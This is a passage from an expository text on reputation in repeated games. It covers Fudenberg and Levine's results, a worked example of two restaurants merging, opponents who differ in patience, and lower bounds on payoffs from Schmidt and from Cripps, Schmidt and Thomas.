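The result also covers noisy outcomes, as long as each long-run player affects only her own outcome and her actions can be told apart statistically. Noise can lower each player's maximum, as it did for the restaurant, but trade-offs between players still cause no loss. Fudenberg and Levine considered only strategies based on what everybody has seen. If two long-run players also used their private knowledge of their past actions, they could coordinate in a way that customers can't predict, and might persuade customers to make choices that no independent behaviour by the players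 would justify. The working paper left the full set of equilibrium payoffs in such games as an open problem.

### When competitors merge

In the version published in 1994, Fudenberg and Levine concluded from this that, in an investment game, two competing capitalists whose conduct is hidden from investors may both become worse off if they merge their firms and split the profits.

For example, suppose two restaurants compete for one customer a day. The customer eats at a restaurant only if he thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that it will work hard. The restaurant he visits earns 1 if it works hard and 2 if it shirks, and the other earns nothing. Meals are good with probability 0.9 after hard work and 0.1 after shirking, and everybody learns whether the customer's meal was good.

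Suppose customers stay with one restaurant until it serves a bad meal and then switch to the other. At δ = 0.99, the restaurant that has the customers averages 0.524 and the other 0.476. Shirking today would add 0.01 to the first restaurant's average payoff, but it would also make the restaurant 80 percentage points more likely to lose its customers, which would lower that average by about 0.038. Both restaurants therefore always work when they have a customer, and their payoffs add up to 1. Bad meals still happen by accident, but they only move customers between the restaurants and don't reduce the total payoff.

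After a merger, customers can no longer punish one restaurant by switching to the other, because the same owners profit from both. They can discipline the firm only by sometimes staying at home. By the calculation for a single restaurant, this lowers the firm's payoff by at least 0.125, so the merged firm earns at most 0.875 and each owner at most 0.4375. Both owners earned more than that before. A merger does not have to lower their payoffs, though, because mutual distrust, with a payoff of 0 for everyone, is an equilibrium before and after it.

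The harm comes from losing a competitor, not from size. If each restaurant had its own separate customer every day, neither could earn more than 0.875 alone, since neither would gain from the other's punishment. A merged firm could do better if its customers punished it only when both meals were bad on the same day. This would happen 1 per cent of the time if the firm worked in both kitchens and 9 per cent of the time if it shirked in one. The threat would then reduce the whole firm's earnings by 0.125, instead of reducing each restaurant's by that much, and each owner could get 0.9375.

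### From a one-time opponent to a patient one

We now return to two players and let the opponent become more patient. In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma of the first section, a patient player 1 gets 0 against one-time opponents but can get almost 8/3 against an equally patient opponent. To study the cases in between, suppose player 1's discount factor is very close to 1 and player 2's is δ₂.

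Player 2 gains 1 today by cheating, whatever player 1 does, and can secure at least 0 in every later period. He therefore cooperates only if doing so adds at least 1 to the value of his future. Since he can never get more than 3 in a period, his whole future is worth at most 3δ₂/(1 − δ₂) in today's units, which is less than 1 if δ₂ is below 1/4. In that case he always cheats, and player 1 gets 0, just as if player 2 played only once.

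Once δ₂ reaches 1/3, he can be willing to cooperate in every period. Player 1 need not do the same. Let a public draw tell her to cooperate with probability x and to cheat otherwise. Player 2 then averages 3x − 1, and he keeps cooperating if

δ₂(3x − 1) ≥ 1 − δ₂, or x ≥ 1/(3δ₂).

Player 1 averages 3 − x, so the most she can get is 3 − 1/(3δ₂):

| Player 2's discount factor | Player 1's highest payoff |
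|---|---|
| below 1/4 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.63 |
| close to 1 | 2.67 |

So in this game a slightly patient opponent is no different from a one-time opponent, and player 1 can earn most of what a fully patient opponent would allow against a moderately patient one.

Players who differ in patience can also trade payoffs over time. Suppose two players with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9 share a prize of 1 in every period. If the impatient player takes it for the first ten periods and the patient one takes it from then on, their average payoffs are 0.65 and 0.90. These add up to 1.55, well above the 1 available in any period. Such schedules are limited, however, because a player who has already had his whole share can't be threatened with losing it. Fudenberg and Levine described what patient players can earn, and Sugaya (2015) extended their description to players with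 unequal discount factors.

Players can differ in patience even if they discount time at the same rate. *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) treats unequal patience as shorthand for a firm that deals with many identical customers in turn. If 100 customers take turns, one a day, and everyone discounts by a factor of 0.999 a day, the firm gives the next day's visit a weight of 0.999, but each customer gives his own next visit, 100 days later, a weight of only 0.90.

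### A patient opponent who dares not respond

A small doubt about player 1 affects a patient opponent less than a one-time opponent. A one-time opponent who expects her to play a certain action best-responds to it. A patient opponent may expect the same action and still hold back, because he worries about what she would do afterwards. Wolitzky explains that the usual argument fails because the patient opponent may suspect that she plays the committed action only until he best-responds to it, and then punishes him as hard as she can. Seeing the committed action a thousand times doesn't refute this suspicion, since the suspected strategy would produce the same play.

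Celentani and colleagues construct an equilibrium of this kind in a game where the players have every reason to agree:

| | Player 2: c | Player 2: d |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: D | 0, −2 | 1, −1 |

Player 2 thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that player 1 always plays C. A one-time opponent would play c whenever he thought C more than 1/3 likely. By the same calculation as in the product-choice game, at most six such opponents could refuse to play c, so player 1 would get at least 1.88 at δ = 0.99.

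If player 2 is a single opponent with a discount factor of at least 0.99, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 averages only 1, even if she is far more patient than he is. She always plays C, and he plays c or d each day according to a public coin flip. He also averages 1. He would like to play c every day, but playing c when the flip calls for d triggers a punishment worth at most 0.81 to him. At δ₂ = 0.99, deviating would be worth about 0.82 to him, while complying is worth 0.99.

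The punishment is credible. It requires him to play d for up to 91 periods, in each of which he expects her to play D with a probability of 6 per cent. If he does so until the end, they play Cc forever. If he plays c in a period when she plays D, they switch permanently to a mixed static equilibrium that is worth −2/3 to him. A one-time opponent would ignore a 6 per cent risk of D, but this one would risk losing the future payoffs from Cc. None of this happens on the equilibrium path, so he never finds out whether she is the committed type, who would have kept playing C.

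### Equal patience

The punishment phase also shows why an equally patient player can't simply wait until her opponent is convinced. While he expects C with probability 0.94, each C multiplies his belief in the committed type by only about 1.06, so 90 of them raise it from 0.1 per cent to about 26 per cent. If δ₂ is 0.999, a risk of 0.6 per cent is enough to deter him, and the phase can last 915 periods. A more patient opponent is deterred by smaller risks, so he learns more slowly. In both cases the phase takes up about 60 per cent of his discounted time, and of hers if she is no more patient than he is.

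Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas proved in 1997 that the problem can be severe even when both players want exactly the same thing. In their example, which Wolitzky gives, each player chooses B or O. Both get 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Each player also has a small chance of being committed to B.

Against one-time opponents, even the smallest doubt would guarantee player 1 a payoff of 1 at every discount factor, because O always gives the opponents 0 and they strictly prefer B as soon as they see any chance that she will play it. With two equally patient players, however, there are equilibria in which both get as close to 0 as one likes, provided that the chance of commitment is small enough and the players are patient enough. Playing B at the right moment would gain player 2 only 1 in a single period, which matters very little to a patient player, so a slight risk to his future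 can deter him.

Wolitzky adds that these bad equilibria disappear if the players can only use strategies with bounded memory, or if they observe each other's actions with noise that leaves every outcome possible.

### When a reputation still works

A threat of future punishment can't deter an opponent who is already getting the least that anyone can force on him. Klaus Schmidt used this in 1993 to show that a sufficiently patient player can still secure the payoff from committing to an action that holds her opponent to his minmax value. In the chain store game, for example, a rival who expects a fight does best by staying out, which gives him 0. The store can't push him any lower, so he has no reason to fear doing what it wants. A very patient store can therefore deter a single persistent rival as well as it can deter a sequence of new ones.

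A reputation for high quality doesn't pass this test. A customer who gets H in the product-choice game receives 2 or 3, and his minmax value is 1, so he could still be made worse off. Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas calculated the general lower bound on player 1's payoff in *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* (1996). Each action that player 1 might be committed to gives her some worst payoff, assuming her opponent's reply leaves him with at least his minmax value. The highest of these worst payoffs is the bound. It applies whatever other types he considers possible, and no higher bound holds in general.

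| Game | Floor against one-time opponents | Floor against a patient opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Chain store | a | a |
| Product-choice game | 2 | 1 |
| Simultaneous prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 |

In the product-choice game, a patient customer can reply to H with l, which pays him 2 but gives the firm 0, so the firm's guaranteed minimum comes from playing L, and it could get that much without any reputation. Cripps and colleagues found that adding committed types with more elaborate strategies doesn't help, as long as those strategies are finitely complicated. In 1997, Robert Evans and Thomas got around this limit with a type that punishes her opponent for failing to best-respond. If player 1 might be that type, her opponent will eventually respond as she wishes when she behaves like it.

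Noise can also solve this problem. Celentani and colleagues assume that player 2's actions affect the probabilities of the different outcomes but never rule any of them out. Even if he always obeys, accidents sometimes trigger the rewards and punishments in player 1's strategy, so he learns her whole strategy and not just how she behaves when nothing goes wrong. If she is much more patient than he is, she has time to teach him, and she can get almost as much as if she had publicly committed to that strategy.

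This can be worth more than any reputation with one-time opponents. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 1 if both cooperate, a lone cheat gets 2 while his partner gets −1, and mutual cheating gives 0. Each intended action goes wrong with probability ε. One-time opponents would always cheat, whatever her reputation. A patient opponent will cooperate all the time with a player who cooperates only half the time, if she punishes him for stopping. Her payoff in every equilibrium is then close to

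3/2 − 2ε,

or 1.4 if mistakes happen 5 per cent of the time. This is the most she can get while leaving him his minmax value.

Player 2 must give some probability to every pure strategy that depends only on a fixed number of past periods, including the complicated one player 1 wants to teach him, whereas in the chain-store game he need only consider it possible that the store always fights. He must also be patient, and she must be much more patient than he is. Any amount of noise is enough in principle, but the rarer the accidents, the longer he takes to learn from them and the more patient she has to be. Celentani and colleagues therefore consider their result most relevant when the noise is substantial.
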